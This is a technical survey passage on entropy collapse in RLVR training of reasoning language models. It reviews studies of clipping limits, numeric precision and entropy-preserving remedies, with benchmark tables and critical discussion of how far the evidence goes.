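The group average is the baseline. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

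### Entropy per token

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, calculate the entropy of these probabilities at each position and average it over the sampled answers to a batch of training problems:

H = average over x and t of [−Σ_v π(v | x, y₁ … y_(t−1)) · ln π(v | x, y₁ … y_(t−1))]

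Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_(t−1) are the tokens written so far, and v runs over the vocabulary.

Average token-level entropy can be low even though the answers still vary. Suppose a model is evenly split between two continuations at ten points in a 200-token answer, and certain everywhere else. Its average entropy is 10 × 0.69/200, or about 0.035, yet it can write any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers with equal probability. The entropy would be the same whether these were different arguments or different wordings of one argument.

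### The early fall

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All are much smaller than the strongest current models. The experiments covered mathematics and programming and used four algorithms, including GRPO. By default, the training objective had no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

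Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell even faster in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

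The timing does not show that the loss of entropy stopped the improvement, because the two curves would look the same if the model had already learned most of what it could from its training problems.

### The entropy–performance fit

Cui and colleagues found that one formula described the relation between entropy H and test accuracy R in all their experiments without an entropy intervention:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

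The constants a and b are fitted separately for each model and dataset. R rises as H falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when H is zero. With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, accuracy is 17 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 36 per cent at 0.3 and 46 per cent at 0.1. The ceiling is 50 per cent, so a model at an entropy of 0.1 can gain only 4 more points.

The formula also made good short-range predictions. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants were the same for three algorithms and changed smoothly with model size, so runs on small models could help forecast the results of larger ones.

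A good fit does not establish that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off at the same pace will fit each other closely. If entropy H were 0.6 · exp(−t/200) after t steps and accuracy were 0.5 − 0.33 · exp(−t/200), one would be an exact linear function of the other, even if neither affected the other. The exponential form adds little evidence, because exp(H) is close to 1 + H when H is small, so the fitted curve is almost straight. Each curve is fitted to more than 200 points, but successive points from one training run are not independent.

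The ceiling is a forecast for a run that continues in the same way, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the designer kept entropy up. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They added an entropy bonus to the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and adjusted its weight automatically to hold entropy near its original level of 0.37. The model kept most of its entropy, which was 0.31 at the end, while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4 per cent to 45.4 per cent.

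But the intervention barely improved performance. A standard run reached 45.0 per cent with a final entropy of 0.018, and keeping entropy about 17 times higher added only 0.4 points. If lack of entropy had been the main obstacle, the gain should have been larger. On AIME 2024, a benchmark of 30 competition problems, the gain was 2.6 points.

Cui and colleagues do not claim that their formula is universal. They note that researchers who used other models or trained partly on data from another source saw different entropy patterns. When Cui and colleagues raised entropy by restraining updates on a small share of tokens, they found no relation between the entropy level and accuracy.

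### Why reinforcing common answers lowers entropy

The direction of the change in entropy depends on whether the answers that score well are already common. For a softmax policy with a separate score for every action, the argument runs as follows:

1. A small change δ(a) in each action's score changes the probability of a by about π(a) · (δ(a) − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by the probabilities.
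2. The changes in probability add up to zero, so entropy changes by about minus the sum of each one times ln π(a).
3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives −Σ π(a) · (δ(a) − δ̄) · ln π(a), which is minus the covariance of ln π(a) and δ(a).
4. An average natural-gradient step changes each score by η · A(a), where η is the step size and A(a) is the advantage.

The change in entropy is therefore about

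−η · Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

When likely actions tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For the ordinary update, the covariance uses π(a) · A(a) instead of A(a).

Suppose a model gives three answers to a problem with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only one is right. If the most likely answer is right, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The table shows the change in entropy for each possible right answer, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last column gives the chance that eight samples all get the same reward.

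| Probability of the right answer | Natural-gradient step | Ordinary step | Group of eight teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls by 0.31η | Falls by 0.10η | 6% |
| 0.2 | Rises by 0.16η | Rises by 0.07η | 17% |
| 0.1 | Rises by 0.15η | Rises by 0.03η | 43% |

For the natural-gradient step, entropy falls if the right answer's probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.45 here, and rises if it is below.

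A model whose confidence is accurate therefore loses entropy on average. If the answer it gives 70 per cent of the time is right on 70 per cent of such problems, the expected fall is 0.17η per natural-gradient step. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute the steep early fall in entropy to models whose confidence already matches the truth well. When a rare answer is right, training raises entropy while that answer gains on the common one, then tends to lower it once the rare answer has become dominant.

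Right answers that are already rare can also become rarer during training. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.1, a group of eight samples misses it 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), and all eight rewards are then 0. Averaged over many groups, the updates still point in the right direction, because the groups that include the answer strongly raise its probability. But updates on other problems can lower that probability, since all problems share the model's parameters. At a probability of 0.01, eight samples miss the answer 92 per cent of the time, and at 0.001 more than 99 per cent. The model may then be in practical lock-in on that problem.

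If two methods both solve a problem, the more common one tends to become even more common, as in Lattimore's bandits with two good arms. The model may end up using a single method and lose entropy without becoming less accurate.

### How closely real training follows the theory

Cui and colleagues tested the formula for the ordinary update on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance was large while entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was smaller for harder problems, where the model's likely answers were less reliably correct.

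A few tokens account for most of the effect. In the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2 per cent. Those tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, twice its actual value, so the covariance of the other 99.8 per cent must be negative on average.

Jin and colleagues found weaker support. In five training runs, they found only small correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from step to step. The two findings are compatible, because two curves can follow the same overall trend while their short-term fluctuations are unrelated. Jin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

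The derivation also assumes that each action in each situation has its own score. Xu and colleagues state this assumption and say that the exact change in entropy is too hard to compute for a large model. In a real network, an update on one problem also changes the probabilities on others, as with the churn in game-playing programs. The covariance formula explains why entropy tends to fall, but it only roughly predicts how much a particular update will change it.

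### What speeds up the fall

Jin and colleagues varied the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to see what affects its entropy. They sampled 16 answers to each of 256 problems, split this batch into parts, and made one update on each part, with four updates per batch in the standard run. The table shows the entropy at the end of training.

| Training run | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| Standard, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
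| Two updates per batch | 0.023 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 |
| Looser limit on falling probabilities | 0.016 |
| Tighter limit on falling probabilities | 0.047 |
| No limits | 0.067 |
| Looser limit on rising probabilities | 0.539 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 |

The limits in the table are clipping thresholds. After the first update on a batch, GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, and one with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε_high and ε_low are normally 0.2.

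The upper clipping limit restricts how much training can raise the probability of rewarded tokens that are rare, but not of common ones. With ε_high at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, whereas one with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Raising ε_high to 0.28 left the model with more entropy than it had before training. The lower limit restricts how much training can reduce the probability of penalized tokens that are rare, so raising ε_low to 0.28 made entropy fall further and cutting it to 0.12 preserved more.

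With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the standard limits and rose faster when Jin and colleagues loosened the upper one. The later updates use samples from a slightly older version of the policy, so they are no longer strictly on-policy. But entropy can collapse without old samples too. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one, and entropy fell to nearly zero along much the same curve in both runs. Their single-update run used a learning rate 2.83 times as high. Jin and colleagues kept their settings fixed, so their run with four updates per batch took four times as many steps. The total change in the model may therefore matter more than the age of the samples.

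The strongest contrast is between positive and negative advantages. The model samples common tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly make those tokens even more likely, while negative advantages return probability to less common ones. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the updates to a stock phrase that is equally frequent in right and wrong answers roughly cancel. Without negative advantages, the phrase becomes more likely every time it appears in a right answer, even if it contributed nothing. This resembles the committal updates that Chung and colleagues produced with a low baseline.

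Jin and colleagues also trained the model on smaller sets of problems, with one update per batch. Entropy ended at 0.118 with the full set of about 17,000 problems, at around 0.09 with 1,246 and below 0.03 with 616. For most set sizes, entropy ended slightly lower when the problems came from a few clusters of similar problems than when they were a random sample. The researchers conclude that less varied data make the collapse worse. But repetition could explain part of the effect of size. Over 400 batches, training would use each of 616 problems about 166 times, compared with about six times for each of 17,000.

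### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Cui and colleagues describe an intense debate over whether RLVR only draws out what a model learned in its original training. They link this view to Yue and colleagues, who ask in the title of a 2025 paper whether reinforcement learning really gives language models reasoning capacity "beyond the base model", meaning the model before RLVR. Cui and colleagues partly agree, since their formula implies a ceiling once entropy runs out, but they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

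Average accuracy can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems, if it improves enough on others that it already solved sometimes. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is more sensitive to such losses. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 30 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time. After training, the rates are 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent, but expected pass@64 falls from 98 to 53 per cent, because 64 samples now probably contain no correct answer to the second problem.

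Jin and colleagues measured both quantities for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 samples per problem. The first five benchmarks in the table test mathematics, which the model was trained on. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions. All figures are percentages. Average accuracy after training is for the run with four updates per batch.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, before and after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64, one update per batch | Pass@64, four updates per batch |
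|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.8 → 72.1 | 95.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| Minerva | 14.4 → 31.1 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 55.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 → 75.4 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 31.4 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8 → 14.9 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.6 → 12.4 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| IF-Eval | 22.7 → 29.8 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 70.4 |

With one update per batch, pass@64 rose on all five mathematics benchmarks, so training does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve in 64 attempts. With four updates per batch, pass@64 fell on three of the five. On MATH500, the model solved 24 fewer of the 500 problems than before training, although its average accuracy had risen by 28 points. Pass@64 on IF-Eval fell in both runs.

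The gains on AIME 2025 should be interpreted cautiously. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points, and Jin and colleagues used it to choose which saved version of the model to test. The table also gives no error margins for variation between training runs.

Results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were also mixed. With one update per batch, pass@64 rose by two to four points on four of the mathematics benchmarks, but on AMC 2023 the number of problems solved fell from 35 to 29 out of 40.

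Even a clear rise in pass@64 would not prove that a model had gained a new ability. If training raised the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 5 per cent, expected pass@64 on that problem would go from 12 to 96 per cent, but the original model could already solve it occasionally. With enough samples, the original would reach the same pass rate. In principle this is true of every problem, because a softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many attempts count as being able to solve a problem. For a user who can draw only 64 samples, a change from 0.2 to 5 per cent is a real gain, regardless of what the original model could do with a million.

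When a checker grades only the final answer, a lucky guess counts as a success, and a model is more likely to guess correctly at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. Pass@k can therefore overstate how many problems a model can reason through, both before and after training.

### Low entropy and lost ability

Low entropy often goes with good average accuracy. Jin and colleagues' model trained on 616 clustered problems ended with an entropy of 0.024 and an average accuracy of 45.1 per cent on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.118 and 44.1 per cent for the model trained on the full dataset. But the model trained on fewer problems was less likely to find a correct answer in 64 attempts, with an average pass@64 of 69.6 per cent compared with 74.4 per cent.

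Across Jin and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks (rank correlations from 0.13 to 0.59). Entropy's correlations with average accuracy were mostly close to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, higher entropy was associated with lower pass@64 on four of the five benchmarks. Entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many problems a model can still solve.

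Entropy is a better guide to how varied the answers are. In both models, it had a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 with a measure of how rarely the answers repeated the same word sequences. But even 0.018 per token leaves room for variety. Over a 1,000-token answer, it adds up to 18, the entropy of an even choice among about 65 million texts, though most of these may be rewordings of the same solution.

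Some of the lost variety is also easy to restore. Dividing all of a softmax policy's scores by 2 before sampling turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.91 and 0.09, and raises the entropy from 0.06 to 0.31. The model now tries the rarer option nine times as often without having learned anything new. If a right answer comes back after such a change, or after many more samples, the model had become unlikely to give it but had not lost it. Dividing the scores also makes mistakes more common, so higher entropy alone does not make the model more useful.

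Training can also do harm that entropy measurements do not reveal. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO both had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed, so the model's confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The problem was worse in a run that rewarded low entropy and milder in runs with an entropy bonus.

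## Trials of remedies in the training of reasoning models

To test whether a model would have learned more if its entropy had not fallen, researchers change one part of training, keep the rest the same and compare the resulting models. They need this comparison because a single run does not show what would have happened otherwise. They measure both single-answer accuracy (the share of sampled answers that are right) and pass@k. A remedy may improve one without changing the other.

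### Clipping limits and random rewards

GRPO normally sets both of its clipping limits to 0.2. The upper limit caps how far repeated updates on one batch can raise a token's probability in a right answer, and the lower limit caps how far they can reduce it in a wrong one. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, raises the upper limit to 0.28, a value that also kept entropy up in Jin and colleagues' runs.

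Real rewards tend to lower entropy by themselves, which makes the effect of the clipping limits hard to isolate. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removed this effect of real rewards by giving answers random rewards instead. Random rewards favour no token, so without clipping the expected change in entropy is about zero, and any steady drift must come from the limits.

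In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a tighter upper limit lowered entropy and a tighter lower limit raised it. With both set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell even though the rewards contained no information. Entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo models.

The limits have these effects because a language model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at most positions. For example, the most likely token might have a probability of 0.97, with all the others sharing the remaining 0.03.

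- A reward for the likeliest token might raise its probability to 0.98. The others then share 0.02, so each has lost a third of its probability and is past the lower limit. Later updates on the batch can't penalise these tokens further, which keeps entropy up.
- A penalty might lower the likeliest token's probability to 0.96. The others then share 0.04, so each has gained a third and is past the upper limit. Later updates can't reward them further, which keeps entropy down.

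The likeliest token itself moves by only about 1 per cent, far inside both limits.

Park and colleagues prove the direction of both effects for positions where one token has nearly all the probability. Such positions are common. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and 86 per cent after 360 steps. When they started from a network with random weights, which gives all tokens about equal probability, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

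The proof assumes plain gradient steps and a separate score for every token, as the covariance formula does. To check the result in a real network, Park and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B after one update with the AdamW optimiser and made four copies. They then gave each copy the same second update, except that one had neither limit, one had only the upper, one had only the lower and one had both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 in that update, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

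### What the limits do to accuracy

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards and removed one limit at a time. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

| Clipping | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
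| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper limit added 5 points to pass@32 and almost nothing to single-answer accuracy. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2 per cent, equivalent to solving between three and four more of the 30 problems. Pass@32 on MATH500 fell from 88.3 to 85.7 per cent, but the runs without the upper limit varied so much on that benchmark that the fall may be due to chance.

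They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of limits. Higher entropy was strongly associated with higher pass@32 on school mathematics problems but had no clear relation to single-answer accuracy. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model.

Clipping limits can't help if the algorithm makes only one update per batch, because each token's probability is still what it was at sampling and therefore no token reaches either limit. Xu and colleagues saw entropy collapse in this setting too, and conclude that strictly on-policy training needs a different kind of remedy.

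### Rounding errors that tighten the upper limit

Training software often stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits. Log-probabilities near −5, for example, are rounded to values about 0.03 apart. Clipping depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which is computed from the difference between their logarithms, so rounding can change the ratio by up to 3 per cent.

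*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rounded ratio is too high on average. This bias looks small, since errors of 3 per cent in each direction raise the average by only about 0.05 per cent. The paper's counts of tokens that reached each limit are stronger evidence. With rounding, more tokens reached the upper limit and fewer reached the lower one, the opposite of what DAPO's settings are meant to achieve.

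Petrenko and colleagues tested a remedy on Qwen3-8B with AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating software tools. Entropy collapsed under DAPO with the usual number formats. They then computed the ratios at full precision and trained in float16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. Entropy rose rapidly, although the algorithm had not changed. They suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may have described the effects of rounding errors rather than a property of the algorithms.

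Their best AppWorld result also came without any entropy control. They trained Qwen3-32B in float16 with RLOO, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. In single attempts, the best saved version of the model completed 79 per cent of 168 normal test tasks and 71 per cent of 417 harder ones, the highest scores on the benchmark when they submitted them. These scores don't measure the gain from float16 alone, because RLOO also avoids the repeated updates that speed up entropy loss.

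### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that act on the few tokens with the largest effect on entropy. Both score each token by multiplying how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is. Clip-Cov leaves a few high-scoring tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises changes to their probabilities. Cui and colleagues report average accuracy gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 per cent for one with 32 billion.

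Most of the highest scores belong to rare tokens in wrong answers. Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0.

- A token with a probability of 0.99 in the only right answer of eight has an advantage of 2.65. Its score is (−0.01 + 0.3) × 2.65, or about 0.8.
- A token with a probability of 0.001 in one of the seven wrong answers has an advantage of −0.38. Its score is (−6.9 + 0.3) × −0.38, or about 2.5.

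A rare token's log-probability can be far below the average, but a common token's is never far above it, because log-probabilities can't exceed zero. The two remedies therefore work largely by keeping training from making rare tokens even less likely, much as the lower clipping limit does.

Measurements by Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, fit this account. They trained models with six algorithms and examined the tokens with positive scores. For five of the algorithms, the top 1 per cent of tokens accounted for 70 to 93 per cent of the total score in wrong answers, but less than 13 per cent in right answers.

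### Giving rare tokens in right answers more weight

STARE, a method from Tencent and Tsinghua University, strengthens the updates that raise entropy. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and whichever one the model samples has an advantage of 1. After a small step of size η, entropy changes as follows:

| Sampled token | Change in entropy | Change times probability |
|---|---|---|
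| Probability 0.7 | −0.14η | −0.099η |
| Probability 0.2 | +0.33η | +0.066η |
| Probability 0.1 | +0.32η | +0.032η |

The last column adds up to zero, apart from rounding. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *STARE* that this holds for any set of probabilities. Entropy therefore falls only to the extent that rewards favour common tokens over rare ones. Under their assumptions, the net change in entropy is a small difference between two large opposing totals, so a slight change in the weights can determine whether entropy rises or falls.

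STARE takes the 10 per cent of tokens in correct answers to which the model gave the lowest probability and multiplies their advantage by 1.1. It does this only while average entropy is below 0.3, and otherwise trains as GRPO does. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the tokens that received extra weight included "but", "instead" and "verification", which often mark a change of direction or a check.

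The table shows single-answer accuracy, in per cent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The baseline is Luo and colleagues' own improved version of GRPO.

| Model | Baseline | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with tools | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |

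With STARE, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 on the two AIME benchmarks was also higher than the baseline's throughout training. These gains are much larger than the 0.4 points Jin and colleagues obtained by keeping entropy up in the same base model. The length of training may explain part of the difference. The baseline's accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 1,000, when its entropy was close to zero, whereas STARE's accuracy kept rising until the run ended at step 5,000.

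Luo and colleagues report these results without error margins. They also claim gains over DAPO and KL-Cov, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they took the DAPO and KL-Cov figures from earlier papers, whose training settings may differ, so the comparison with their own baseline is more reliable.

Without the entropy target, a weight of 1.01 was enough to slow the fall in entropy, weights of 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and a weight of 2 made training diverge. Entropy then settled at a level high enough to hamper learning. With the target, any weight from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy close to 0.3.

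Xu and colleagues use a similar idea without a fixed target. Before each update, their method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups so that the total rise equals the total fall. If the falls total 3 and the rises total 1, OPEFO halves the updates that lower entropy and multiplies those that raise it by 1.5, so both totals become 1.5. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B with six mathematics benchmarks and report better final performance than with GRPO, a fixed entropy bonus, DAPO's looser limit, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov.

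### Why a fixed entropy bonus is hard to set

The bias from an entropy bonus with a constant weight τ grows with the number of alternatives, and a language model has an enormous number of them. Suppose that at some position one token is worth 1 more than each of 150,000 others. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus then gives the good token these probabilities:

| τ | Probability of the good token |
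|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9997 |
| 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 |

At a weight of 0.05 the bonus has almost no effect, but at 0.1 the model writes mostly noise. The right weight also changes during training. When all the answers in a group are right, every advantage is zero and only the bonus acts on the model. This happens more often as the model solves more problems, so a weight that was too small at first may later be too large.

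Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes both failures in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. He changed the training in five versions:

1. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's sampled answers became alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled.
2. The second and third versions used a fixed entropy bonus. With a small weight, entropy still collapsed. With a large one, it rose until the model's text was incoherent.
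3. The fourth version raised the upper clipping limit instead, which only delayed the collapse.
4. The fifth version combined a raised upper limit of 0.28 with Clip-Cov, which held back 0.02 per cent of tokens. Entropy swung up and down by shrinking amounts, reached about 0.73 and then drifted towards 0.64 by step 750.

This is one developer's account of one project, and it gives better evidence about entropy than about accuracy. Between steps 500 and 750, the fifth version gained 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so these gains represent about three more correct answers on the first and two more on the second. On sets of 500 questions, the fifth version was still the best of the five, though its average accuracy was 30.8 per cent in one test and 23.1 per cent in another, and Verma has not resolved the difference. He also reports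 other runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy moved erratically, and some in which low entropy accompanied useful learning.

### Bonuses that adjust during training

An adaptive bonus changes its weight in response to measured entropy. Petrenko and colleagues built one into a method called REPO. REPO reduces a token's advantage if the token is more likely than average at its position and raises it if the token is less likely. One version is equivalent to an entropy bonus but uses less memory than computing the bonus exactly, because it needs only the probability of the sampled token instead of the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

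REPO doubles the weight when entropy is below its level at the start of training and halves it when entropy is above that level. If the weight becomes very small while entropy is still too high, REPO reverses the weight's sign to push entropy down. ADAPO uses the same kind of feedback to adjust DAPO's upper clipping limit, moving it by about 5 per cent at a time between 0.2 and 0.32.

Petrenko and colleagues tested REPO and ADAPO on AppWorld and on AIME problems. Policies trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy over training. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and reached higher test accuracy than GRPO and DAPO, the algorithms they modify.

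Across saved versions of the models, test accuracy was higher when the total entropy up to that point in training was higher. But this correlation is weak evidence, because a running total grows with every step and accuracy usually grows too, even if neither affects the other. The correlation was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on AIME-style problems, which left little to discover.

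One retraining experiment tests more directly whether a narrowed model has lost the ability to explore. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with GRPO, DAPO or REPO, then continued training the best version of each on AppWorld. They also ran the two stages in reverse order, and repeated the second stage three times in each case. The GRPO models, which had little entropy left, learned the second task poorly. The DAPO models and especially the REPO models kept exploring and did much better. A benchmark score at the end of the first stage would not reveal the GRPO models' difficulty with later learning.

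### Rewarding rare final answers

Unlike entropy bonuses, optimistic rules take into account how often the learner has tried an option. Counting how often a language model has produced each text is of little use, because the model seldom writes the same long text twice. But a mathematics problem has far fewer final answers than solution texts, so Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, give a bonus to final answers that the model has rarely produced.

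A bonus for rarely given answers can provide a learning signal when every sampled answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 seven times and 15 once, and both answers are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from this group, because all the rewards are 0. Suppose each answer also earns a bonus of 0.1/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given that answer so far. If it has given 12 a hundred times and 15 once, the bonuses are 0.01 and 0.1, and the update makes the model less likely to answer 12.

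If the algorithm adds the bonus before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the answer 15 gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer of the eight. The designer could avoid this by adding the bonus after the division or skipping the division. Two methods that lead to the same final answer also get the same bonus, so it does nothing to stop a model from settling on one of them.

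Petrenko and colleagues cite two related methods that also change the reward. One, by He and colleagues (2025), adds a reward based on how an answer's probability ranks within its batch. The other, by Chen and colleagues (2025), trains the model to maximise pass@k itself.

### Good accuracy with almost no entropy

If entropy were the main limit on performance, methods that preserved more of it should produce better models. Yu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same 8,000 problems. The table shows the larger model's results on MATH500, in per cent. Single-answer accuracy is measured on one answer, generated by always picking the most probable token. The last column estimates, on a separate set of problems, how much of its original variety of valid solution methods the model kept.

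| Training | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@64 | Variety of methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, which reduced its accuracy more when it had 64 attempts at a problem than when it gave one answer. Its single-answer accuracy was close to GRPO's, at 61.0 per cent against 63.8 with 3 billion parameters. But its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, was the lowest at both model sizes, and at the smaller size it was 85.6 per cent against GRPO's 93.0.

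DAPO improved single-answer accuracy but not pass@k, the opposite of the pattern in Park and colleagues' trial. The two results are hard to compare because DAPO changes other things besides the clipping limit, such as which problems the model trains on and how much each token counts.

The methods ranked differently depending on model size and the measure used, and their ranking did not match their order by entropy. Averaged over five benchmarks, single-answer accuracy was highest with Clip-Cov at 3 billion parameters and with KL-Cov at 7 billion. Clip-Cov's entropy at 3 billion was among the lowest. These rankings are uncertain because Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and the AIME benchmarks are small.

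The mismatch arises partly because average entropy mixes several kinds of variation. It can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, because it words the same solution more uniformly, or because it drops a valid method. Only the last removes a way of solving the problem. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same problems for the two untrained models and ten trained ones. Entropy per token was higher in the wrong answers for all 12 models, clearly so for ten. A remedy that raises average entropy may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong answers.

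To measure variety, they sorted valid solutions by main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over them. If a model uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective number is 2.8. If training changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it drops to about 1.8, although all three remain possible. Every trained model they could assess had lost some variety. Models that kept more of it tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only six methods at one size and five at the other, and a language model judged which solutions were valid.

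Clip-Cov is missing from the table because its 7-billion-parameter run broke down. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, though their results table gives 72.8 per cent for the earlier step. The model's answers grew longer until they reached the length limit, and the share of answers with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

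Once nearly every answer fails, most groups have zero advantages, so the model has almost no signal to help it recover. Clip-Cov can't help then, because its scores depend on the same advantages. It is unclear from a single run whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown, and it kept Verma's model stable. Yu and colleagues recommend tracking answer length and reward variation alongside entropy.

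## Evidence from recommendation, hiring and medical data

Records from real systems show only the outcomes of the options that were chosen. An employer that rejects an applicant without an interview, for example, does not learn how the interview would have gone. In a laboratory, researchers can train the same model twice with one setting changed and compare the results.

### The missing outcomes

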